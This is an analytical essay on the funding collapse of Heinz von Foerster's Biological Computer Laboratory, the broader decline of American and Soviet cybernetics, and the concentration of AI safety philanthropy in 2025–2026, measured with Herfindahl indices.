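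Whether a project passed depended heavily on the reviewer. The Defense Department issued no detailed criteria, and one of its officials told the auditors that there should be none, so each reviewer decided what "direct and apparent" meant. Army headquarters restored 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 physics projects, and the final review rejected 47. The Navy also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for more speculative work, read the clause broadly and disqualified no projects. It kept a project of nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural science that the auditors thought questionable.

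The dates suggest that the amendment was not the only cause of the BCL's loss of funding. The lab had already gone from seven grants to three before Congress passed it. The two AFOSR grants of October 1969 have end dates a year later, so the review does not appear to have cut them short. AFOSR then made the lab another grant, "Toward Direct Access Intelligence Systems", which ran from 1 October 1970 to the end of September 1972. Military support for the BCL therefore continued for about two years after the strict clause ceased to apply.

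The amendment could still have hurt the lab by making its work harder to defend. Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, reports that von Foerster said research on cognition had no application to a military mission, and that the lab therefore became ineligible for Pentagon money. The new grant of 1970 shows that the lab did not lose its eligibility immediately. But the Defense Department now wanted a written statement of each project's military purpose, and a director who didn't believe his work had one would have struggled to help a friendly official write it. ARPA's example suggests that a more accommodating researcher and official might have won approval for the same work.

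### The end of Wooster and Swanson's directorate

The BCL's supporters at AFOSR were Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, civilians who ran its Directorate of Information Sciences. They funded unusual research at several universities in the United States and Europe. Swanson was close to several scientists in the BCL's circle. When she lost her position, she was planning a new centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, and the BCL group was to take part.

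Ernst von Glasersfeld, who worked at Georgia on an AFOSR contract, later described how suddenly the funding ended. His contract was due to expire in December 1969, and AFOSR telephoned to invite him to Washington, where it would renew the contract with more money and at least one extra post. When he returned from holiday on 6 January, he found a telegram saying that there had been no money since December. He and three other employees had no idea what to do. Von Glasersfeld believed that the Air Force had forced Wooster and Swanson out mainly because they were civilians.

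Müller calls the BCL's crisis an immediate result of these changes, and the letters he prints support him. On 15 July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Gotthard Günther, the philosopher on his staff, that the directorate no longer existed and that it was unclear who would take over its projects. He was travelling to Washington almost every other week to look for funding, but old sources kept disappearing and new ones were available only briefly. Everyone there was afraid of dismissal or transfer. Meanwhile, the lab's staff were working past midnight and through the weekends on proposals and reports.

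None of the letters that Müller prints mentions the Mansfield Amendment. Müller learned of its importance in a 1998 interview with Umpleby, a former student at the lab. Its absence from the letters is some evidence that the people involved attributed their trouble to losing particular officials. This isn't conclusive, because applicants seldom learn why an office has become cautious, and the amendment may have influenced the officials who refused them. It may even have contributed to the closing of the directorate, although von Glasersfeld gave another reason.

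Günther's project was the first at the BCL to lose its funding. On 21 August 1970 Edward Jordan, the head of the electrical engineering department, told him that AFOSR would not support his new proposal on logic. Günther lectured more and more in Hamburg, although he would have liked to come back. That same summer AFOSR agreed to fund von Foerster's own proposal, for a computer system that people could question in ordinary language. Whoever succeeded Wooster and Swanson at AFOSR had rejected the philosopher's proposal but funded the project that sounded most like engineering. Either the amendment or the change of staff could explain that choice.

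### The search for substitutes

Between 1970 and 1973 the BCL's members sent out at least seven proposals. Müller lists them, and the dates of the 25 grants show which ones were funded.

| Date | Sent to | Project | Sum requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Office of Education | Information storage and retrieval (continuation) | $139,000 for one year | No further grant |
| August 1970 | AFOSR | Direct access intelligence systems | $69,875 for the first of two years | Grant to September 1972 |
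| June 1971 | AFOSR | The same (continuation) | $50,000 for the first of two years | No support after September 1972 |
| October 1971 | NSF | Planning for public "cognitive" computer systems | Not listed | No grant |
| February 1972 | NSF | Cognitive technology | $917,841 over four years | Refused |
| June 1972 | AFOSR | Computers for non-numerical information | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | POINT Foundation | *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* | $16,000 | Grant for 1973–1974 |

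Most of the proposals shared the idea that individuals knew far too little of what their society as a whole knew. Von Foerster and his colleague Paul Weston wanted to change this by connecting terminals in homes and workplaces to a network of databases that held more than numbers. A user would type a question in everyday language, and the system would store it and reply with either an answer or a further question that led towards one. The plans reminded Müller, who read them thirty years later, of the early ideas for a non-commercial internet.

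The largest request went to NSF in February 1972. Von Foerster hoped that NSF's new programme, Research Applied to National Needs, would take over research that the Pentagon no longer supported. This was a reasonable hope, since the auditors had noted that NSF's 1971 budget request included extra money for good projects dropped by the Defense Department and similar agencies. The BCL assembled a team that included an educational researcher, a linguist and a composer, and asked for about $230,000 a year, more than three times what it had requested for the first year of its last AFOSR grant.

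NSF turned the proposal down. In *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, a history written for the University of Illinois, Hutchinson says that this refusal made the lab's closure inevitable. Umpleby says the programme's staff turned it down because they did not know the history of cybernetics or how to continue it. He may be partial, as a former member of the lab, and the reviews that von Foerster kept suggest that the objections also had some substance.

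Müller quotes four of the anonymous reviewers but doesn't say which proposal each had read. A specialist in the physiology of perception thought that the planned machines could not handle even the known range of human mental states. A reviewer who seemed to be a computer expert wanted a different programming language. Another, probably a social scientist, doubted that a project mainly about the nature of cognition would benefit society much. The harshest, who knew the work on artificial intelligence at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

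Müller takes these reports as a sign that interdisciplinary work is precarious, because each expert judged the plan from inside one field. That is a fair reading of the remark about the programming language, but the doubt about feasibility is harder to dismiss. Around the end of the century, Müller pointed out to von Foerster that the problem was still unsolved and asked what the chances of success had been. Von Foerster said they had been "extremely good". A sensible funder in 1972 could have admired the idea and still declined to spend $917,841 on it.

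By the summer of 1972 the lab barely existed. Von Foerster wrote to Günther on 1 August that he had one assistant left, that he was paying her and all other expenses himself, and that he would send a copy of the latest proposal when he could afford to make one. In May 1973 he met the director of the last government office that had not refused him, and learned that it would not help either.

The only new sponsor was the POINT Foundation in San Francisco. Its grant supported a course and a book, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, which students and staff put together in 1973–1974. Hutchinson says that people in the field still consider the 523-page anthology one of the best overviews. But the sum requested from POINT was less than 2 per cent of the sum requested from NSF, and was too little to fund a laboratory.

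The university might have replaced the lost funding, but relations had soured. In 1969 students on a course that von Foerster helped to teach had published *The Whole University Catalogue*, an irreverent guide to the campus. Critics said it was obscene and discussed drug use, parents' groups protested, and von Foerster had to defend himself at a hearing. Without outside money he would have to return to ordinary teaching in electrical engineering, which he did not want. In the summer of 1974 he told Jordan that he would retire, and he recalled that Jordan sighed audibly with relief. He still had twelve graduate students, and the lab took two more years to wind down. According to the scholar Stefano Franchi, whom Müller cites, nobody at the university remembered the BCL ten years later.

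### How much depended on two officials

The Air Force still had research money in 1970, and AFOSR remained open, but the BCL had lost the people there who understood its work and could argue for it. In June 1972 it sent a proposal to AFOSR's Directorate of Electronic and Solid State Sciences, an unlikely place for research on language and knowledge. Although von Foerster was approaching the lab's most frequent sponsor, he was in effect starting again with a new office.

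Karnofsky argued for letting a few well-informed people choose grants. Wooster and Swanson were such people, and they could back a laboratory that mixed logic, biology and computing without first persuading a specialist in each. The reviews of 1970–1972 suggest that such a laboratory might have fared badly with ordinary panels. But Wooster and Swanson's understanding of the work left with them. Funding that depends on one official's judgement can end with a reorganisation, even if the institution stays rich and nobody has found fault with the research.

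The loss of Wooster and Swanson can explain only part of the lab's decline. Its grants had thinned out in 1968 and 1969, while both were apparently still in their posts, and Hutchinson writes that von Foerster had trouble convincing his Pentagon sponsors of the value of the language project, let alone the philosophy and the experimental courses. The lab also had two more years of AFOSR money after the directorate closed, so it fell less abruptly than von Glasersfeld's group.

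Two years of notice should have been enough to find another sponsor if one was ready to pay. Von Foerster used the time to write long proposals, but he had few relationships outside the military. NSF had last supported the lab in 1963, and the Public Health Service in 1966. If he had kept a small grant from either agency through the late 1960s, some official there would have known the work by 1970. Instead, he had to explain cybernetics from the beginning to people who first encountered it in a request for almost a million dollars.

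## Whether lost funding explains the decline of cybernetics

Müller's judgement that the BCL declined "due to a lack of funding only" is about one laboratory. Lost funding alone doesn't explain the decline of American cybernetics as a whole, because the field was already struggling before the money stopped.

Funders liked cybernetics in the 1950s. According to *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Stephan's review of Kline's history of the field, grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics did well, and Wiener's book, despite its mathematics, had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. But after the 1950s engineers and computer scientists largely stopped using the word "cybernetics" for their own work, and by 1964 many people thought it overused. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, also writes that the field had fallen out of fashion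 in Western universities by 1964. Military money was still plentiful then, five years before the Mansfield Amendment.

Umpleby describes the late 1960s as a productive period for research at the BCL, so Müller can be right about the laboratory even if the wider field was already in decline.

Hutchinson says that cybernetics "had been dissolving anyway" as research money moved into cognitive science, computer science, robotics and AI, where people put its ideas to more immediate use. On this view, funders kept paying for research on minds and machines, but in these neighbouring fields. Lost funding is then only part of the explanation, because something must have made those fields more attractive.

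### Disagreement, degrees and retirements

Umpleby's suggestion that the movement "perhaps" never came together fits what happened to its founders' work. He sorts it into four lines of research.

| Founders | What their work became | Main professional homes |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Computing and AI associations |
| Norbert Wiener | Control systems within electrical engineering | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
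| Warren McCulloch | "Second-order" cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Research in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics and a group within the International Sociological Association |

The first two lines joined professions with plenty of employers. The other two depended on much smaller groups.

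Information theory shows how a narrower definition could help a subject. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded it with a paper published in 1948, the same year as Wiener's book. Shannon ignored what messages mean and measured only how much uncertainty they remove. A message that gives the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever depends on the toss. Wiener wanted to model how animals and machines deal with their surroundings, which is much harder to put into equations. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, another review of Kline's book, Auerbach (2017) takes this difference to be the main reason why information theory outlasted cybernetics. The comparison is useful because both subjects grew out of wartime research. But Shannon also worked for a telephone company that had an obvious use for his results, so the subjects differed in their sponsors as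 well as their ideas.

Disagreement about fundamentals does not always end a field, either. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, notes that in 1970 it was still unclear whether computer science was a science, because so many of its problems came from human-built machines. Computer science already had departments by then, and it survived despite the doubt.

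Cybernetics had almost no departments. The BCL's students were enrolled in other subjects. Murray Babcock and Paul Weston, who built two of its best-known machines, were electrical engineers, and others studied psychology or mathematics. A course on problem-solving that began in 1968 drew 70 students, but the electrical engineering department and the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences had to offer it. Graduates who wanted to continue in cybernetics generally needed a job in another field's department.

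Cybernetics was also losing its founders. Wiener died in 1964, Ashby went back to England in 1970 for family reasons, and von Foerster had retired by 1976. Auerbach summarises Kline as saying that cybernetics faded by the end of the 1960s because its leading figures died and a younger generation had less sympathy for it. Government money still funded much of the work in cognitive science and AI at the time.

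The effects of retirement and lost funding are hard to separate, though. A programme that depends on its founder's grants may well close when the founder retires, whereas a department with its own budget can advertise the post. Umpleby reports that cybernetics programmes usually closed when their founders retired, but he doesn't list the programmes or say who paid for each, so his observation is compatible with both explanations.

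In 1987 members of the American Society for Cybernetics met in St. Gallen, Switzerland, and chose, for reasons unrelated to lost funding, to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Membership fell to about a hundred. The field was already small by 1987, so the decision helps explain why it stayed small, but not why it declined.

### The split from artificial intelligence

Umpleby dates the split between cybernetics and AI to the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College where AI began as a field. He says that the brain researchers valued work that explained cognition and the engineers work that led to useful machines, and that the two groups had little to do with each other afterwards.

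The break was probably slower than that. According to Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, the AI founders Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell attended the first conference on self-organising systems in 1959, alongside McCulloch, von Foerster and the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt. They described their work as part of a common movement. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, also calls the relations between the fields in the 1950s complex. Asaro dates the firm separation to the end of the 1960s and attributes it partly to struggles over funding and partly to AI's growth into a separate discipline.

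The two fields also came to use different tools. The BCL built analogue machines, in which physical quantities such as electric currents stand for numbers. One of them, the "numarete" designed by Weston, counted objects placed on a 12-by-12 grid of photocells. Each circuit in its first layer compared a cell with its neighbours to detect the edge of a shadow. An object has two edges in any row it crosses, so the number of objects in a row was half the number of edges, and a second layer of circuits computed the total. The machine took a fifth of a second to count the objects and cost $1,200 to build in 1961.

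The group planned a version with up to 400 by 400 cells but stopped when the Office of Naval Research cancelled its support. Asaro dates the cancellation to the end of 1963, although the Navy grant on Müller's list ends in 1961. So at least one line of the BCL's work ended because a funder withdrew, well before the crisis of 1970.

A deeper problem was that the BCL's machines were hard to reproduce. Another laboratory would have needed months to build a numarete before extending it, and two hand-built copies of a more complicated machine might behave quite differently. Researchers could copy a computer program onto tape and run it elsewhere with little change. By the middle or late 1960s, digital simulations dominated the conferences on self-organising systems that cyberneticians had helped to start, and Asaro thinks these simulations eclipsed the BCL's kind of machine.

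Digital computers had become cheap and easy to use because governments and businesses had invested enormous sums in them. Most of that money would have gone into computers anyway, so it was not taken from cybernetics. But it gave AI researchers a better tool every few years, while cyberneticians who preferred analogue machines gained much less. The split therefore supports Hutchinson's account better than Müller's.

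### AI laboratories under the same law

American AI laboratories also depended on military money. In 1962 the Pentagon's ARPA set up an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. By 1965 the office was spending $15 million a year, much of it on large multi-year grants to a few centres such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its Project MAC at MIT, which combined Minsky's AI work with research on shared computers, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970.

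The AI laboratories' funding was at least as concentrated as the BCL's. By about 1970 Licklider's old office was responsible for most of the Pentagon's basic research in computing and about half of its applied research. The office did not use peer review, and an official with a good idea had to persuade only two superiors. The AI laboratories therefore depended on a few sympathetic officials, as the BCL did on Wooster and Swanson at AFOSR.

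But ARPA's office could replace its officials without losing its programme. Each director in the 1960s could pick a successor, and Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, a young computer graphics researcher. Robert Taylor, who became director in 1966, recalled having become "heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision" of computing. When Wooster and Swanson lost their positions, AFOSR had nobody to keep supporting work like the BCL's.

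The AI laboratories also had institutions around them that supported computing. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT did so in 1968. NSF put its support for computing under a single office in 1967 and over the next three years committed $12.3 million to training, courses and computer-assisted teaching. Industry wanted the graduates. American sales of computing and related equipment rose from $1.5 billion in 1960 to $10.5 billion in 1970, and companies such as IBM ran their own research laboratories.

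The 1969 law still affected them. Some officials thought they would only have to rewrite project descriptions to put more emphasis on applications, and the National Research Council says they were often right. Licklider had already justified Project MAC to the military as a command-and-control programme, although its real aim was much broader. Over the following years, ARPA moved towards applied work, and much of the basic research in computing passed to NSF. By the time Licklider returned to run the office in 1974, it had come under pressure to produce results quickly. Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975.

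AI research suffered from the law and the mood behind it, but survived. NSF already had a computing office that could take over funding for some of the basic research. The BCL's largest proposal to NSF went to a programme for solving national problems, not to an office for its own subject.

The University of Illinois department that housed the BCL still had military funding in the early 1970s. ARPA was then paying for ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer project at the university. Asaro credits the machine to the Digital Computer Laboratory, which was part of the same department. But ILLIAC IV was hardware with obvious uses, so its funding doesn't prove that an equally useful BCL project would have won support.

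The American comparison favours Umpleby's explanation over Müller's, because a field with departments, employers and a second public funder survived a shock that the BCL did not. But earlier grants had helped to build those departments and train their students. The Macy Foundation had paid for meetings and the Air Force for research projects, and neither left behind a department of cybernetics. What funders paid for in the 1960s may have mattered more than the loss of their money in 1970. Even so, the same spending might have achieved less for cybernetics, which had no growing industry to hire its graduates.

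### Soviet cybernetics

In the Soviet Union, by contrast, cybernetics gained state support. The Soviet press had denounced it in the early 1950s as an American pseudoscience. After Stalin's death, three mathematicians, Anatoliy Kitov, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, defended it in a leading philosophical journal, and by 1959 it had a national council. The Communist Party endorsed it in 1961 as a tool for building communism. About 1,000 specialists attended a conference on its philosophical problems the next year, and later in the decade the Academy of Sciences made it one of four divisions of Soviet science.

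The supporters never agreed on what cybernetics was. According to Peters, Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Andrei Markov on networks of probable causes, Lyapunov on set theory and a fourth mathematician on algebraic logic. In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev complained that the subject was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences". The geneticist Nikolai Timofeef-Ressovsky used the word to mean a mix-up, saying "a complete cybernetics" after he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

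Official favour made the confusion worse by attracting people who joined mainly for protection. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) explains that geneticists, whose subject Stalin's government had suppressed, could work under the name of "biological cybernetics", and structural linguists became "cybernetic" linguists. This helped Soviet science, but it gave the field members with little in common. By 1967 the council's sections included chemistry, transport and justice.

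Gerovitch writes in the standard history, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), that Soviet cybernetics had become "a shallow fashionable trend" by the end of the decade. Klaus Galensa, reviewing the book for Computing Reviews, notes that the flexible language of cybernetics first helped it bring many disciplines together, but its terms then became so ambiguous that they threatened the project. By the 1970s little held the Soviet field together beyond its name and an interest in computer modelling, and "informatics" replaced it in the 1980s.

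State support was less generous in practice than these honours suggest. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute opened in Moscow in 1963 to design a computerised system for managing the whole economy. Its staff worked in a few crowded rooms and had no computer until 1967, when they received a slow, unreliable machine that they had to install in a local high school. Their new building was not ready until the mid-1970s. Officials who feared losing power to computers kept delaying the economic reform with reviews until it stopped. Gerovitch (2008) points out that the Soviet nuclear and space programmes overcame much harder technical problems, and looks for political reasons why the computer networks failed.

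The Soviet case therefore can't show what cybernetics would have done with unlimited money. But state backing, with councils, conferences and a place in the Academy, did not produce agreement on what the subject was, which supports Umpleby and Shalizi. The backing may have helped cybernetics last longer, since it kept its official standing in the Soviet Union long after American engineers had dropped the word. Peters also warns against blaming the decline entirely on the ideas, because many Soviet technologies showed early promise and later stagnated. He cites the historian Loren Graham's finding that the health of Soviet science in general depended more on funding than on freedom.

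### Whether absorption counts as failure

Shalizi wrote that cybernetics dissolved into the other sciences, but his note *Cybernetics* also credits it with helping to start new fields such as cognitive science and spreading about a dozen useful ideas and pieces of mathematics. That is a good record for a discipline, and whether the outcome counts as a failure depends on what people wanted from cybernetics.

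Mead had wanted a common language in which researchers from different disciplines could work on human problems together. By that standard cybernetics failed, because researchers took the terms they needed and went on working within their own disciplines. This also hurt the members of the field. Someone who had spent ten years on cybernetics at the BCL could not easily move into a computer science department, even though computer scientists were using some of the same ideas.

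When disciplines absorb a field, they can also lose good ideas, because they take only what suits them at the time. Babcock's doctoral project at the BCL in 1960 was a network of artificial nerve cells whose connections grew stronger with use. Today's neural networks also learn by changing the strength of their connections, although by different rules. AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s mostly preferred to program computers with symbols and logical rules. Historians of neural networks long overlooked the serious work others had done before 1970. Auerbach thinks the success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has vindicated Wiener's approach over that of Minsky, McCarthy and Simon.

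If cybernetics had survived as a discipline, more people might have kept working on such networks during those years. They might not have got much further, however, because deep learning also needed fast digital computers, which came from the industry that had made the BCL's analogue machines obsolete. So absorption may have caused only a short delay.

Cybernetics spread new ideas but did not become a lasting field, so a funder would count it as a success only if the aim was to spread ideas. The Macy Foundation paid only for meetings, so this was roughly the result it could expect.

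### Records that could settle the matter

The best test of Müller's explanation as applied to the whole field would be whether funding fell before students and researchers left in the 1960s. If it did, that would greatly strengthen Müller's explanation, whereas departures while budgets held steady would greatly strengthen Umpleby's. Historians would need yearly totals of the money that AFOSR, NSF and the other agencies gave to cybernetics, including work no longer called by that name, along with counts of students, papers and academic posts. Müller's list of the BCL's grants is a start, but it doesn't include the amounts.

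University records could show why the other programmes closed. A dean's refusal to refill a paid post after a founder retired would be evidence of academic resistance, while money would look more important if a programme closed because its last contract had expired. It would also help to know what jobs the BCL's graduates took later, particularly whether any tried and failed to start programmes elsewhere.

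The most useful papers on the BCL would be AFOSR's files on the closing of Wooster and Swanson's directorate and NSF's file on the 1972 proposal. The reviews von Foerster kept show what individual referees disliked, but not how the programme's staff reached their decision or whether they had money to spare. For the Soviet Union, the budgets of the Council on Cybernetics and its institutes would show how much funding accompanied the official praise.

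## How concentrated AI safety funding is

Rough yearly funding totals exist for AI safety, but not for American agencies' spending on cybernetics. Coefficient Giving gave about 72 per cent of the money given by the main philanthropic grantmakers in 2025, and expects to give about 54 per cent in 2026. The 2025 share is fairly reliable for the grantmakers counted. The fall in 2026 is much less certain because it depends on the plans of a few other organisations that publish little about their grants.

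### From $1 million to $168 million

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Californian nonprofit, about a decade ago, and their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Much of the other early money went to training and to young research centres. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with Stanford. Coefficient Giving reports that the project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains around 100 at a time.

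By 2024 Coefficient Giving was committing $168 million a year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also grew, distributing $2 million in its first round at the end of 2019 and about $19 million in 2021, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2024 it distributed $41 million, about a quarter of Coefficient's figure.

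Concentration seems to have increased between 2024 and 2025, the year Coefficient published its appeal for more funders. Four grantmakers have usable figures for both years. Coefficient's funding rose from $168 million to $351 million, and Longview's from less than $30 million to just over $60 million. SFF's fell from $41 million to $35 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund's from $5–6 million to $1.2 million. Coefficient's share of the combined total therefore rose from about 69 per cent to about 78 per cent.

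### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The most complete list of current funders is Manifund's bulletin, updated on 1 November 2026. Its compiler used public grant lists, job advertisements and some private messages, and says many of the numbers are best guesses. A dash in the table means there is no figure.

| Grantmaker | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
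| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | — | 100 | 12 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | 10 | 2 |
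| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **140** |

Squaring the amounts and dividing by the square of the total gives the same HHI as squaring the shares. For 2025:

HHI = (409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² = 173,368 / 320,582 ≈ 0.54

That is equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. For 2026:

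HHI = (1,000² + 250² + 200² + 100² + 100² + 64² + 45² + 40² + 20² + 11² + 10² + 8² + 4²) / 1,852² = 1,130,922 / 3,429,904 ≈ 0.33

This is equivalent to 3.0 funders of equal size. Coefficient's squared share accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54 in 2025 and 0.29 of the 0.33 in 2026, so a mistake about Coefficient or total funding could change the result a lot, while a mistake about one of the small funds would hardly affect it.

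Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other grantmakers together expect to increase their giving from $157 million to $852 million. Nearly half of the $852 million comes from four organisations with a zero or a dash for 2025: the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Lightcone Commons and the GTR fund. Some of this growth may only reflect missing 2025 figures. Astralis, for example, gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months and may have given some of that in 2025.

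### Whether Coefficient's $1 billion is right

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion more broadly, as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics as well as AI. If Manifund is right, the table overstates Coefficient's share. But in May *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* had already forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with other donors' money on top.

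This is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's expected total giving. According to The Next Web (2026), Berger expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That would leave about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. The two figures may measure different things. Coefficient's AI commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If Coefficient counts such grants in full when it approves them, its commitments for 2026 will exceed what it pays out that year. Alternatively, Coefficient may have increased its planned giving after Berger spoke.

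The public grants database is too incomplete to settle the matter. By mid-October it showed about $287 million for 2026 in the two relevant funds, less than the $352 million that Coefficient says it committed in August alone. It also lacked Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

The 2025 figure of $409 million may be too high, because it combines $324 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may not have gone to AI. If we use Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead, its share for 2025 is 69 per cent and the HHI is 0.50. With either figure, Coefficient gave more than twice as much as all the other funders on the list combined.

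### How firm the other plans are

The four largest entries after Coefficient make up $650 million of the 2026 column, and none of them rests on published grants:

- The OpenAI Foundation's June grants were to come to more than $130 million. By 1 November it had not published a list of them, and the $250 million is Manifund's estimate.
- Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down. A later job advertisement said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
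- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, but that covers all its areas, including animal welfare.
- Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Astralis $60 million, while Longview and Macroscopic stay at their 2025 levels of $60 million and $30 million, Coefficient's share would be 67 per cent and the HHI would be 0.47, only a little lower than in 2025. Funders can also give more than planned. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) first estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, with Tallinn as the only donor. The main round alone came to $63 million after Moskovitz joined. Lightcone Commons expected about $20 million for its first round and now expects $45 million.

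The table below compares these cases and a further one in which Coefficient gives $800 million to AI safety. That figure assumes that about $200 million of Berger's total goes to the other causes.

| Case for 2026 | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Lower figures for the next four grantmakers | 67% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Coefficient gives $800 million | 48% | 0.28 | 3.5 |

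Double counting makes much less difference. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants; the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund; and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient's money, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

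Missing donors could matter more. Climate philanthropy came to $9–15 billion in 2023, so the 20-to-1 ratio of climate to AI safety philanthropy in Coefficient Giving's October 2025 appeal implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. The four grantmakers with figures for that year account for about $245 million. Coefficient may have used a broader definition of AI safety, or the usual lists may omit many donors. If the 2025 list missed $200 million from many small donors, Coefficient's share that year would be 53 per cent instead of 72, and the HHI would be about 0.30.

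### Counting donors instead of grantmakers

Critics of the field tend to count donors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reports that she traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who together have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. That total covers many years and includes Bankman-Fried, whose money is gone. A count for 2026 has to start with the grantmakers and trace their money back to its donors.

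Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million. The launch post for Lightcone Commons (Habryka, 2026) tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn for the first round. If Moskovitz's contributions come on top of Coefficient's $1 billion, he and Tuna account for about $1,034 million, or 56 per cent of the 2026 total. Tallinn accounts for about $45 million. Treating the rest of each row as a single donor raises the HHI from 0.33 to 0.35.

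But several rows are pools. Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund serve several donors, and Astralis says that no single donor dominates its money. If all the money in those three pools came from small donors, the index would fall back to 0.33. So the two corrections nearly cancel out, unless the pools also contain money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Lightcone's round has also more than doubled since its launch, and its site no longer shows how much most donors gave. Even if Moskovitz supplied all the extra money, his and Tuna's share would rise only to about 57 per cent.

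The 2025 donor shares are less clear, because Coefficient has not said how much of the $200 million or more from its other donors went to AI. If none of that money went to AI, Good Ventures supplied the full 72 per cent. If all of it did and the grants are in the database, Good Ventures supplied 37 per cent. The lower figure is very unlikely, since Coefficient works in about a dozen areas.

The gap between Good Ventures' share as a donor and Coefficient's share as a grantmaker could widen as more people give through Coefficient, which was advising over 20 individual AI safety donors in October 2025 and dozens by May 2026. If Coefficient directed another $200 million from these donors to AI safety in 2026, none of it already in the table, Good Ventures' share would fall to 49 per cent and Coefficient's would rise to 58 per cent.

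### How many people decide

Coefficient employs 75 of the roughly 140 people in the table, or 54 per cent, the same as its share of the money. But the 75 include part of its operations and communications staff, and only 43 people work on its AI grantmaking teams. If those 43 move $1 billion, that is about $23 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that a new recruit would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

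Few of the 43 take part in any one decision. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. This way of deciding is close to what Karnofsky wanted in 2016, when the sums were much smaller.

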